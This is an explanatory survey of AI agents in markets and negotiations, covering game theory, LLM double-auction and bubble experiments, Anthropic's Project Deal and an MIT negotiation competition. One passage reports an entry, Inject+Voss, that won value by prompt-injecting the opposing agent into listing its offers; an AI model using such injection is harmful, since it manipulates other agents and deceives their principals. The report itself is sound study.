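# AI agents in markets and negotiations: strategic behaviour and the robustness of mechanisms

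## AI agents, games and mechanisms: the basics

In markets, an AI agent is a software system that chooses actions such as prices, bids or offers for someone else. Today it is usually a large language model (LLM) with access to some tools. Pricing algorithms have been around for years, but agents that can buy things are newer. OpenAI's first agent, Operator, which types and clicks in a web browser as a person would, dates from January 2025 (Hadfield and Koh, *An Economy of AI Agents*, 2025). The other party to a deal may now be an AI agent too. Economists analyse such situations with game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and mechanism design, which studies which rules lead self-interested participants to a good outcome.

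One small sale introduces most of the vocabulary. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the LLM Claude, had copies of Claude trade its employees' belongings. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reproduces the haggling over a folding bike. An agent acting for an employee called Rowan posted that it wanted a bike of any kind and had up to $100 to spend. Celine's agent replied with a ten-year-old folding bike that needed some work, at about $75. Rowan's agent brought up the tyres and the latch and offered $55. Celine's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65.

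Rowan and Celine are the principals, the people for whom the agents act (a principal can also be a firm). Each principal has a reservation value, the worst price they would accept, which is a maximum for the buyer and a minimum for the seller. Suppose Rowan would have paid at most $100 and Celine would have taken no less than $40. The surplus, or gain from the trade, is the buyer's reservation value minus the seller's, here $60. At a price of $65, Rowan gets $35 of the surplus and Celine gets $25. At $90, Rowan gets $10 and Celine gets $50. The price only divides the surplus, but if the agents fail to agree, the principals lose all $60.

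Reservation values are normally private information, known to one party but not the other. Rowan's agent revealed much of this information in its first post. The figure it gave was a budget, since Anthropic gave every participant $100 to spend, and Rowan's true maximum for a worn bike may have been lower. Celine's agent could see the post and opened at $75, though a hard bargainer might have opened at $95.

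### What an agent receives and returns

Before the market opened, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions an LLM reads first. The agent then received the messages in a channel on Slack, an office chat program. On its turn it could post an item, make an offer or close a deal, all in ordinary text, and nobody approved the result. An LLM agent therefore takes in a prompt, a history and the latest messages, and produces more text, including a price. Its parameters normally stay fixed while it negotiates, so anything it has learned about the other side is in the text it can still see.

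Hadfield and Koh compare the prompt to an incomplete contract, because a principal cannot write down in advance what the agent should choose in every case. The agent has to fill the gaps and may do so badly. One of the Claude agents, for example, bought its principal a snowboard that he already owned. An error like this costs one person some money, but errors can also affect third parties through prices. According to Hadfield and Koh, this does not happen when each buyer is too small to move the price and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Independence looks doubtful when a handful of models serve millions of buyers.

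Much of the older research on algorithms in markets concerns a very different kind of agent. Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates by trial and error the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. It keeps a table with one number, Q, for every pair of situation and action. After each round it moves the number for the action it took a little way towards what it has just experienced:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (payoff + δ × best Q in the next situation)

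Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on the future. Suppose a seller has bikes that cost $40 each and can price them at $55 or $65. To keep the table small, there is only one situation. α is 0.1, δ is 0.9, and every entry starts at zero. The algorithm sets the price at $65, sells a bike, and earns $25, so the entry for $65 becomes 2.5. Next it sets the price at $55, sells a bike, and earns $15, so the entry for $55 becomes 0.1 × (15 + 0.9 × 2.5), or about 1.73. Then it tries $65 again and nobody buys. The entry for $65 falls to about 2.48, which is still the higher of the two. Most of the time the algorithm picks the action with the highest entry, but occasionally it picks one at random.

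A Q-learning algorithm of this kind has no information about bikes or rivals, except for any past rival prices included in the "situation". It needs a great many rounds before its table is any good. An LLM is trained on text that includes economics textbooks and accounts of how people bargain, so it can make a sensible offer in the first round. Unlike a Q-table, it also responds to wording. The drawback of this flexibility is that its goals are hard to pin down. A programmer using Q-learning at least knows which payoff goes into the formula, but with LLMs, as Hadfield and Koh put it, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

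### The bike as a game

Now suppose a second seller offers an identical bike. Neither seller would accept less than $40, and each seller's agent must ask either $55 or $65 without seeing the other's ask. Rowan's agent buys at the lower ask and tosses a coin if the asks are equal. This is a game, which consists of participants, the actions open to each, what each knows when it acts, and a payoff to each for every combination of actions. The average profits are as follows, with Celine's first.

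| | Rival asks $55 | Rival asks $65 |
|---|---|---|
| **Celine's agent asks $55** | $7.50, $7.50 | $15, $0 |
| **Celine's agent asks $65** | $0, $15 | $12.50, $12.50 |

A strategy is a complete plan that names an action for every situation the participant could face. In a single round with nothing to observe, it is just an ask. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. If both agents ask $65, either can raise its profit from $12.50 to $15 by dropping to $55, so that is not an equilibrium. If both ask $55, an agent that moves up to $65 loses the sale. Both asking $55 is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though both sellers, but not Rowan, would be better off if both asked $65.

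In a repeated game, the same participants play the same round repeatedly and can react to what happened before. Suppose a buyer like Rowan comes along every week, and each agent's strategy is to ask $65 until the other asks $55, then ask $55 for ever. An agent that undercuts gains $2.50 in the first week ($15 instead of $12.50) and loses $5 in every later week ($7.50 instead of $12.50). If a dollar next week is worth δ dollars today, undercutting is not profitable as long as 2.5 ≤ 5δ/(1 − δ), which means δ is at least one third. In that case $65 is an equilibrium price in the repeated game, though not in a single round, and high prices sustained by this kind of threat are collusion.

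Unlike people, software agents can also read each other's source code and make their choices depend on it. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2004 result by Tennenholtz that this can sustain cooperation even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the type of game in the table. The sellers' agents could then hold the price at $65 in a single round.

The principals are players as well, because they choose the agents' instructions. The economist Thomas Schelling observed long ago that people can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than they are. This is easy to arrange with an AI agent, and Hadfield and Koh sketch a two-stage game in which people first pick their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. In the earlier example, the bike is worth $100 to Rowan and $40 to Celine. If Celine tells her agent never to go below $80 and Rowan's agent will accept any price up to $100, her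 instruction gets her at least $80. But if Rowan has told his agent never to pay more than $50, there is no deal, and both lose what they would have gained from a sale.

### Mechanisms, and three separate questions

A mechanism is the set of rules that turns participants' messages or bids into trades and payments. The two sellers faced a very simple mechanism in which the messages were their asks, the lowest ask won, and the winner received what it asked. Anthropic's Slack channel had even looser rules, with agents taking turns but otherwise bargaining in free text.

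Changing one rule changes the game, even if the agents stay the same. Suppose that the sellers can ask any amount, that Celine's minimum is $40 and the rival's is $50, and that neither knows the other's minimum. If the winner is paid its own ask, Celine's agent wants to ask just less than the rival, so it has to guess what the rival will ask. If the winner is instead paid the *loser's* ask, Celine's agent can ask its true minimum of $40. If the rival also asks its true minimum, Celine's agent wins and is paid $50. Its own ask determines whether it sells, but not how much it is paid. Rules like this have to work on agents that the designer did not build. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, a call for research proposals, makes this a condition and excludes work that needs control over how every agent is designed or trained.

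Three questions about the two sellers are easy to confuse. The first is how their agents will behave under the given rules, such as whether they will ask $55 or $65. The second is which rules would make the agents behave well. The third is which assumptions about the participants' knowledge the first two answers depend on.

Equilibrium analysis alone is not enough to predict how agents behave. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans in which no agent gains by changing only its own, but the definition does not guarantee that agents will find one. The evidence that Hadfield and Koh collect is mixed. Several studies found LLM choices consistent with the textbook model of a rational agent, others disputed that LLMs have stable preferences, and GPT-4 Turbo, the best model on one 2024 test of strategic reasoning, scored only 33% better than guessing. That model is several generations old, so its score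 is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the best available predictions for powerful systems as a mixture of extrapolation from current models, Nash equilibria for agents with unlimited computing power, and optimal strategies for agents with limited computing power.

Choosing good rules is a design problem, and any solution depends on its assumptions. UK AISI gives the example of a 2015 result by Carroll, which showed that a principal who does not know everything an agent could do should pay it a fixed share of the output. The proof assumes that the agent cannot severely harm the principal, for example through sabotage, and one would not want to assume that about an AI agent.

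The premises about knowledge are the easiest to overlook. The analysis of the table assumed that both sellers know the payoffs, that each knows the other knows them, and so on without end, which economists call common knowledge. It also assumed that each seller had thought of every possibility, including that the rival might post a second listing under a false name. Being unaware of a possibility is different from thinking it unlikely. Whether AI agents meet these premises is mostly an open question. Hadfield and Koh found little work on whether they have stable beliefs, let alone beliefs about the beliefs of others.

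### Where such agents are in use in late 2026

Pricing is the oldest use. Hadfield and Koh note that algorithms already drive pricing on digital platforms, and that algorithmic pricing reached German petrol stations in 2017, well before LLM agents. Sellers have also begun to adapt to machine buyers. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a Gartner survey in which 39% of senior marketing leaders had tailored product information, pricing or offers to decisions made by machines and agents.

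Public evidence on negotiation between firms is more limited. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reported in July that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts and that companies were still working out how much authority to give them. This trade outlet's account does not establish how common the practice is.

Shopping agents have had the most attention. Late in 2025 OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which let people buy through ChatGPT. It ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for communication between agents and merchants that OpenAI built with the payments company Stripe. According to Fortune (2026), the process was prone to errors and merchants disliked the fee; OpenAI retired Instant Checkout in March 2026. Its successor, ChatGPT Wallet, followed on 13 November. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that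 lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details, at first only for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the user reviews the items and the total and approves with a fingerprint or a face scan, and the card network then issues a substitute card number for that purchase. OpenAI expects to let users approve purchases in advance later, within a spending limit or a category.

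Google has its own standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which is meant to let agents, shops and payment firms connect without building a separate integration each time. According to Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, Google began gradually rolling out checkout inside its AI search and Gemini app in Canada on 4 November, and plans to introduce a simpler way for merchants to join in 2027.

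Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (21 October 2026) announced a gateway for outside agents, a set of terms for those agents, and Agent Profiles, which let a customer authorise an agent and set a spending limit or require approval of each purchase. Walmart promised the profiles for November, according to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Medianews described the gateway as a coming beta version for businesses and developers.

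Other companies limit agents' access. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse shopping agent in September and is in court with Perplexity over the start-up's browser agent, and eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's restrict or block some agent activity, according to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox*. Gap and Coach let agents browse but not buy.

The amounts are still small. Digiday cites a forecast that AI agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from start to finish in 2026. Holiday sales alone should exceed $1 trillion, and AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). These agents also do little bargaining in the game-theoretic sense. Under ChatGPT Wallet, the merchant controls the price and the agent accepts it or looks elsewhere, so most evidence on how AI agents bargain with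 each other comes from experiments.

Even when prices are fixed, AI agents often fail to do what their principals want. This autumn the card company Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reports that 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. In more than half of the failures, according to NDTV Profit, the agent bought something that did not match the stated requirements. That is over a fifth of all trips. Who pays for such a mistake depends on the companies' terms. American Express covers some charges that result from an agent's error, while Best Buy holds the customer responsible.

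## Whether trading agents reach competitive prices

A shopping agent usually accepts or rejects a merchant's price. On a stock or commodity exchange, buyers and sellers both make offers, and those offers determine the price. Economists have a precise theory of what that price should be, which they began testing on people in the 1940s and have recently started testing on LLMs.

A competitive equilibrium is a price at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. Suppose four buyers value one unit of a good at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and four sellers have costs of 3, 5, 7 and 9. At a price of 5.50, three buyers want a unit but only two sellers will sell. At 7.50, two buyers want a unit and three sellers will sell. Any price between 6 and 7 is a competitive equilibrium, with two willing buyers and two willing sellers. The buyers at 10 and 8 then trade with the sellers at 3 and 5, and the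 surplus (the buyers' total value minus the sellers' total cost) is 18 − 8 = 10, the most this market can produce.

More trades would reduce the surplus. Suppose the buyer at 10 buys from the seller at 7, the buyer at 8 from the seller at 5, and the buyer at 6 from the seller at 3. Each pair gains 3, so the three trades yield a surplus of 9. This is 1 less than with two trades, because the third trade brings in a buyer who values the good at 6 and a seller whose cost is 7. If all eight traders trade, the surplus is only 28 − 24 = 4, however they pair up. Allocative efficiency is the surplus the traders realise divided by the largest possible surplus, so it is 100% with two trades, 90% with three and 40% with four.

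In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks. The continuous version displays the highest bid and the lowest ask, and a trade happens as soon as someone accepts the other side's quote. The three-trade outcome could easily arise in a first round, at prices of, say, 7.50, 6.50 and 5, with everyone who trades making a profit. But the seller who got 5 has seen another seller get 7.50 and will hold out for more next time, while the buyer who paid 7.50 will bid less. As prices converge between 6 and 7, the buyer who will pay at most 6 and the seller who will accept no less than 7 drop out, and efficiency rises to 100%.

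### People, and programs that quote at random

Vernon Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, tested whether students trading with one another would reach competitive prices. Each student got a card with a private value or cost, and anyone could raise a hand and shout an offer. The market closed after five to ten minutes, then reopened with the same cards. In the first test, the values and costs ran from $0.75 to $3.25, and the competitive equilibrium was six trades at $2.00. Smith didn't tell the students this. The average price was $1.80 in the first period and $2.03 in the fifth. Smith measured convergence with a coefficient α, the standard deviation of prices around the equilibrium price as a percentage of that price. α fell from 11.8 to 3.5, which means the standard deviation fell from about 24 cents to 7 cents.

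Smith's table has no efficiency figures, but some can be calculated from his counts of who traded. In the fifth period there were six trades, none involving a buyer with a value below $2.00 or a seller with a cost above $2.00. So the right six buyers traded with the right six sellers, and efficiency was 100%. In the fourth period one pair too many traded, so efficiency was at most 93%.

Even human traders did not always reach competitive prices. When every seller had the same cost of $3.10, prices stayed about 20 cents above the competitive level and came down only in a later experiment in which Smith paid the students. When only sellers could make offers, as in a shop, some buyers overpaid in the first period and then refused high offers, and prices stayed below the equilibrium. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports that market power reliably pushes prices away from the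 competitive level, but telling traders everyone's values and costs does not.

Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how much of this success is due to the traders being people. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, they replaced the people with programs that quoted random prices. These "zero-intelligence" traders learned nothing and did not seek a profit. Preventing them from buying above their value or selling below their cost was enough to raise efficiency to nearly 100%.

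Under that constraint, the one of the four buyers above who values the good at 10 draws bids between 0 and 10, so about half of them exceed 5, while the buyer who values it at 4 never bids more than 4. High-value buyers and low-cost sellers therefore tend to trade first, without trying to. If the constraint is removed, both buyers are equally likely to trade. Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure.

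The details of that structure matter a great deal. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, noted that Gode and Sunder cleared all outstanding quotes after each trade, which made the programs draw new ones. In simulations with 200 random traders, average efficiency was 91% with this rule, but below 50% when quotes stayed in place and each trader had only one chance to quote. The shapes of supply and demand also matter. *Time Matters* (2021) describes how the computer scientist Dave Cliff found that random traders perform worse than people when, for example, all sellers have the same cost, and that adding a very simple learning rule eliminates the difference.

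Efficiency also does little to distinguish between traders, because people and constrained random programs score almost the same on it. According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), Gode and Sunder therefore proposed measuring trader intelligence by profit dispersion, which compares each trader's profit with what it would have earned at the equilibrium price. Profit dispersion would also matter to a principal, who can get a bad deal even in an efficient market.

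*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, argues that if good market rules can make even random trading efficient, they should matter even more when the traders are opaque software. That may be right, but random traders never hold out for a better price, and an LLM might.

### LLMs in Smith's market

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Smith's first test with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all copies of one model. For each of three models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they ran ten markets of five rounds. Up to 300 times per round, the software picked an agent at random and gave it the chance to make an offer. The agent was told to maximise profit and could see its own value or cost, the best bid and ask, and the history of offers. A new bid had to be higher than the standing bid, and if it reached the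 standing ask, the two agents traded at the ask. Asks worked the same way in reverse.

The table shows averages over the ten markets for the first and fifth rounds. The last row covers Smith's single class of students, with efficiency calculated from his counts.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | α | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6, then 3.5 | $2.00, then $1.82 | 20.1, then 15.6 | 47%, then 67% |
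| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5, then 6.2 | $2.33, then $2.13 | 27.6, then 11.7 | 79%, then 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4, then 4.1 | $1.94, then $2.24 | 24.7, then 28.1 | 83%, then 72% |
| Students | 5, then 6 | $1.80, then $2.03 | 11.8, then 3.5 | 67–100%, then 100% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini converged in anything like the way people do, and after five rounds its prices were about as scattered as the students' had been in their first. GPT-5.4 fell to 36% efficiency in the fourth round. Its average price of exactly $2.00 in the first round looks perfect, but fewer than half the available gains were realised. (Five trades are enough for full efficiency in this market, because the sixth buyer and the sixth seller both value the good at $2.00 and gain nothing from trading.)

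The main cause was that most improvements to a bid or ask were only $0.01, the smallest step allowed. Such small steps protect an agent's margin, but closing a one-dollar gap takes a hundred of them, a third of all the turns in a round. Gemini agents accepted the other side's quote when the gap was still around 50 cents, while GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until it had almost vanished, and the round often ended first. The prompt mentioned a cap on orders without giving the number, so the agents had little way of knowing how long they could wait.

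Struski and colleagues concede that longer rounds might have produced more trades, but argue that slow convergence is still a problem because the market is inefficient until it converges. This argument is stronger for a market that closes at a fixed time than for one that runs all day. They also don't report a run with random traders under the same 300-turn cap, which would have shown how much of the shortfall was due to the LLMs and how much to the cap. Still, all three models traded under identical rules and efficiency ranged from 36% to 91%, so the traders clearly matter more than Gode and Sunder's result suggests.

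The agents also made odd offers. In GPT-5.4 markets, whichever side quoted second almost always opened at its own reservation value, which left it no profit, although it could have opened with a tougher offer and revised it later. GPT-5.4 mini conceded in larger steps as a buyer than as a seller. Over 90% of the sellers' improvements were one-cent steps, while nearly 40% of the buyers' were larger than 25 cents. The average price was above $2.00 in every round, so a principal who used such an agent to buy would have overpaid. Supply and demand in this market are symmetric, so the difference between buyers and sellers must come from the model.

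Existing theory does not help much with agents like these. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) proves that repeated double auctions can settle only on competitive equilibria (of a kind that allows for transfers between traders), but it assumes that traders bid exactly what the good is worth to them, whereas the LLMs mostly tried to get a better price than that.

The results also make collusion harder to identify. If LLMs that make no threats or agreements already trade above the competitive price, a high price is weak evidence that they are colluding. So is repeated one-cent undercutting, which some researchers have read as a sign of collusion. Studies that let sellers message each other, such as *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), therefore need to compare them with LLM sellers who cannot, rather than with the competitive price.

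### Assets that can be resold

Each buyer in Smith's market wants the good for its own sake, but someone may pay more for a share than it is worth in the hope of reselling it for even more. When enough traders do this, they create a bubble, in which the price rises far above the asset's fundamental value (the value of the payments it will bring).

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used an experiment known for producing bubbles among people. Each trader starts with 4 shares and 100 units of cash and trades for 30 rounds. A share pays 0.4 or 1.0 per round with equal probability, so 0.7 on average, while cash earns 5% interest. A share is therefore worth 14, since 0.7 is 5% of 14, and the experimenters buy back every share at that price at the end. Trading takes place in a call market, which collects all the orders in a round and then sets the one price at which the most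 shares change hands.

Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market, and 19 markets with people. They measured mispricing as the mean squared difference between the price and the asset's value of 14. Mispricing was 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for GPT-4o, so their prices were typically off by less than 1. The worst model, GPT-3.5, scored 26.4, an error of about 5. The average price in the human markets scored 429.8, an error of about 21.

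The models mispriced the asset in different ways. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, GPT-3.5 produced a steady rise with no crash, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below the fundamental value of 14 before recovering. But their bubbles were much smaller than those in human markets, and Henning and colleagues concluded that LLMs generally price assets near fundamental value, as textbook theory predicts.

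That conclusion has not held up as a general rule. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models, including newer ones, in a market where six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset pays 3 per period on average and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 60. The forecasts themselves set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts a price of 60, the price is 60. Mistakes that everyone shares are also nearly self-fulfilling. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, and each agent earns over 90% of the maximum reward for accuracy.

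Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. By that measure, o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in every run, Qwen3-32B in 40% of runs, and people in five markets out of six. The other ten models never did. Three of those, GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini Flash models, forecast 60 or very close to it throughout. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched its reasoning off, so more reasoning did not always prevent them. The researchers suggest that bubbles form when agents can extrapolate a trend but can't quite recognise that it is unfounded.

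The two experiments differ in more than their models. Henning's prompt stated that each share would turn into 14 units of cash, while Saxena's agents had to work out the fundamental value themselves. Saxena's agents also made forecasts but did not trade. Several of the better models could identify the experiment, which was first published in 2008. Saxena and colleagues doubt that this drove their results, because none of the models knew how high the bubble had been. But the models that forecast 60 could have done so by remembering only what the asset was worth.

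### Similar agents and mixed ones

It could be dangerous for many traders to run on the same model, because the copies may make the same mistake at the same time. In Saxena's markets of identical agents, 14 of the 15 models either produced a bubble every time or never did. Using identical agents made the market predictable, but whether it was also stable depended on the model.

Bubbles became harder to predict when different models traded in the same market. Saxena and colleagues combined six models, two that always produced bubbles on their own and four that never did. Bubbles formed in 52% of 50 runs, sometimes after 25 calm periods. Henning and colleagues had found limited evidence of this in their three mixed markets, where prices stayed near 14 in two and a noticeable bubble formed in the third.

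A majority of sober agents failed to hold the price down because they adapted. To study this adaptation, Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini-3-Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. It began by forecasting 60, earned too little, and switched to predicting what the others would predict. It then earned an average of 536 per period, against 388 for the Qwen agents, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. A GPT-5 Mini agent in its place adapted more cautiously and earned only 320, but the price took longer to peak. Neither model prevented a bubble in any run. A strategy that earns more for one agent's principal can thus make the whole market more volatile, though Gemini-3-Flash had an unfair advantage, since it sometimes cited the pricing formula, which nobody had given it.

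This is decent evidence that diversity does not guarantee stability, but it doesn't show that mixed markets are generally more fragile, since only one mixture of six models has behaved this erratically. The scenario people usually have in mind, in which thousands of copies of one model read the same bad news and all sell at once, is still conjecture as far as these experiments go. Saxena's markets had no outside shocks, and neither Saxena's nor Henning's markets mixed people with LLMs. Struski and colleagues did not mix models, though diversity might have helped in their market, because a few Gemini agents willing to accept a gap of 50 cents could have got the GPT-5.4 agents trading.

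## Who gains when AI agents negotiate

Competition between many traders leaves little room to haggle. In the double auction with four buyers and four sellers, the competitive price had to lie between 6 and 7. A single buyer and a single seller usually have far more room. Their bargaining range is the set of prices that both would accept, from the seller's reservation value up to the buyer's. For Celine's folding bike, with the reservation values assumed earlier, it runs from $40 to $100. There are two main theoretical answers to which price the two will agree on.

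### How theory divides the surplus

John Nash proposed the first answer in 1950. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, compared with what each would have without a deal. At a price p, the product is

(p − 40) × (100 − p)

At a price of $50, the product of the two gains is 10 × 50 = 500. At $65, the price the agents agreed on, it is 25 × 35 = 875. The maximum is 30 × 30 = 900, at $70, which splits the surplus equally. Nash showed that maximizing this product is the only rule that meets four conditions. The deal must leave no possible gain unused, and parties in identical positions must gain equally. The deal must also stay the same if either party measures its gains in different units, or if deals the parties would not have chosen anyway are removed.

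The outcome depends heavily on the alternatives to a deal. If Rowan can get an equally good bike elsewhere for $80, he will pay at most $80 for Celine's, and the solution drops to $60.

Nash left out the haggling itself. Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982 has the parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. Suppose Celine's discount factor is 0.9, Rowan's is 0.8, and Celine's agent makes the first offer. Let x be Celine's share of the surplus when her agent proposes, and y be Rowan's share when his agent proposes. Celine's agent only has to offer Rowan what waiting a round would be worth to him, which is 0.8y, so x = 1 − 0.8y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − 0.9x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

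x = (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 0.71

Celine gets 71% of the $60, and the price is about $83. If Rowan's agent goes first, the price is still about $79, so Celine's patience raises the price much more than moving first does. When both parties have a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 53%, and the split approaches Nash's 50% as both become more patient.

Rubinstein's parties agree in the first round because each knows the other's reservation value and patience, and so can work out what the other will accept. When this information is private, negotiations can drag on and worthwhile deals can fail. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, covered later, shows how hard this is to avoid.

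So far the agents have only been claiming value, that is, dividing a fixed surplus. They can also create value by changing the deal. If delivering the bike costs Celine $5 and is worth $20 to Rowan, including delivery raises the surplus from $60 to $75. At a price of $82.50, each of them gains $37.50 instead of $30. An agent has to learn what the other side cares about to find a trade like this, and it has to ask for something in return to profit from it.

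### The same bike for $65 and for $38

In Project Deal, Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once for the same 69 employees. Two copies used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, and did not know which one they had. One of the all-Opus copies was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods. The employees did not know which copy was real until they had filled in a survey about all four.

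Employees did better with Opus. They completed about two more deals on average, and they also got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so either effect is worth 12% or 13% of a typical deal. The folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent but for $38 with Haiku, to the same buyer. (Celine's real minimum was presumably below the $40 assumed above, unless Haiku ignored it.)

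These price effects almost cancel if both sides upgrade their agents. In a price negotiation, the side with the better agent gains mainly at the other's expense, so buyers and sellers each have a reason to buy one even if together they gain little.

Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the results are good evidence that the stronger model helped. However, it did not randomise which deals took place. Anthropic acknowledges that if Opus was also better at finding keen buyers, the price figures overstate its skill at haggling. A principal would benefit either way.

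The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, employees rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split is compatible with chance, but with so few people, chance would be hard to rule out even if many of them had noticed a difference. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence, and they are unsurprising because a principal can't see what price a better agent would have got.

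Telling an agent to be aggressive made no detectable difference. Sellers who asked for tough bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for tough bargaining did not pay less. But employees chose their own instructions, so those who asked for tough bargaining may have differed in other ways from those who asked for friendly bargaining.

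Project Deal was a pilot among volunteers who worked together, traded cheap things and had $100 of their employer's money to spend. One of them told Claude he wanted to seem nice rather than come across as a haggler. A company that sells to strangers would have fewer scruples, and it could tune its agent to exploit the buyers' agents.

### Warm agents and ruthless ones

Instructions mattered more in a competition at MIT in which people wrote the prompts themselves. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) recruited 278 participants from over 40 countries, whose agents conducted 180,098 negotiations over a rental contract, a job contract, and the price of a table or a chair. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so this is early evidence. Another LLM scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness).

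Warm agents earned more on average, but only because they reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations, they earned less per deal than cold agents. Dominant agents claimed more per deal but had longer conversations, and long conversations more often ended without a deal.

For example, suppose each negotiation is over how to divide $60. A tough agent that takes $40 but closes only half its deals averages $20 per negotiation. A friendly agent that takes $28 and closes 90% averages about $25. Which agent is better depends on how much the principal loses when a deal fails. A principal who can try another seller a minute later loses much less than one who can't, and might prefer the tough agent.

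MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents routinely walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" built rapport first and then used what it had learned to get as much as possible, which worked well. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by analysing its objectives, how important each issue was and when it should walk away.

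Another strong entry, Inject+Voss, claimed value effectively through prompt injection, which means sending text that an LLM mistakes for a legitimate instruction. It asked the other agent to list its offers from first to final and promised not to look at the answer.

Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random, so warmth itself may not be why warm agents got better results. People who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways.

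### Knowing what the other side wants

Inject+Voss gained by discovering private information. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) gave agents such information directly and found that they used it poorly. Two copies of the LLM Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, delivery and warranty. Random weights set how much each term mattered to each agent. In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other's priorities and advice on how to exploit it.

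The table shows each side's average result over 100 negotiations per row, on a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract).

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. The seller's loss is small enough to be due to chance, but the buyer's gain is not, and a competent seller should have captured at least some of that gain.

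The agents did model their counterparties. Cosentino and colleagues had an LLM read the reasoning that each agent wrote before its messages. By the middle of the negotiation, over 70% of the informed buyers' claims about the seller's main priorities were correct. Those buyers had been given the priorities in their prompt, but even uninformed agents did better than chance.

The agents failed to trade concessions. When an agent moved its offer towards what the other side wanted, it usually made no progress on its own priorities, and sometimes did worse on them. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who kept theirs. In the bike example, this would be like Celine's agent working out that Rowan wanted delivery and adding it without raising the price from $70. The surplus would rise by $15, but Rowan would gain $20 and Celine would lose $5.

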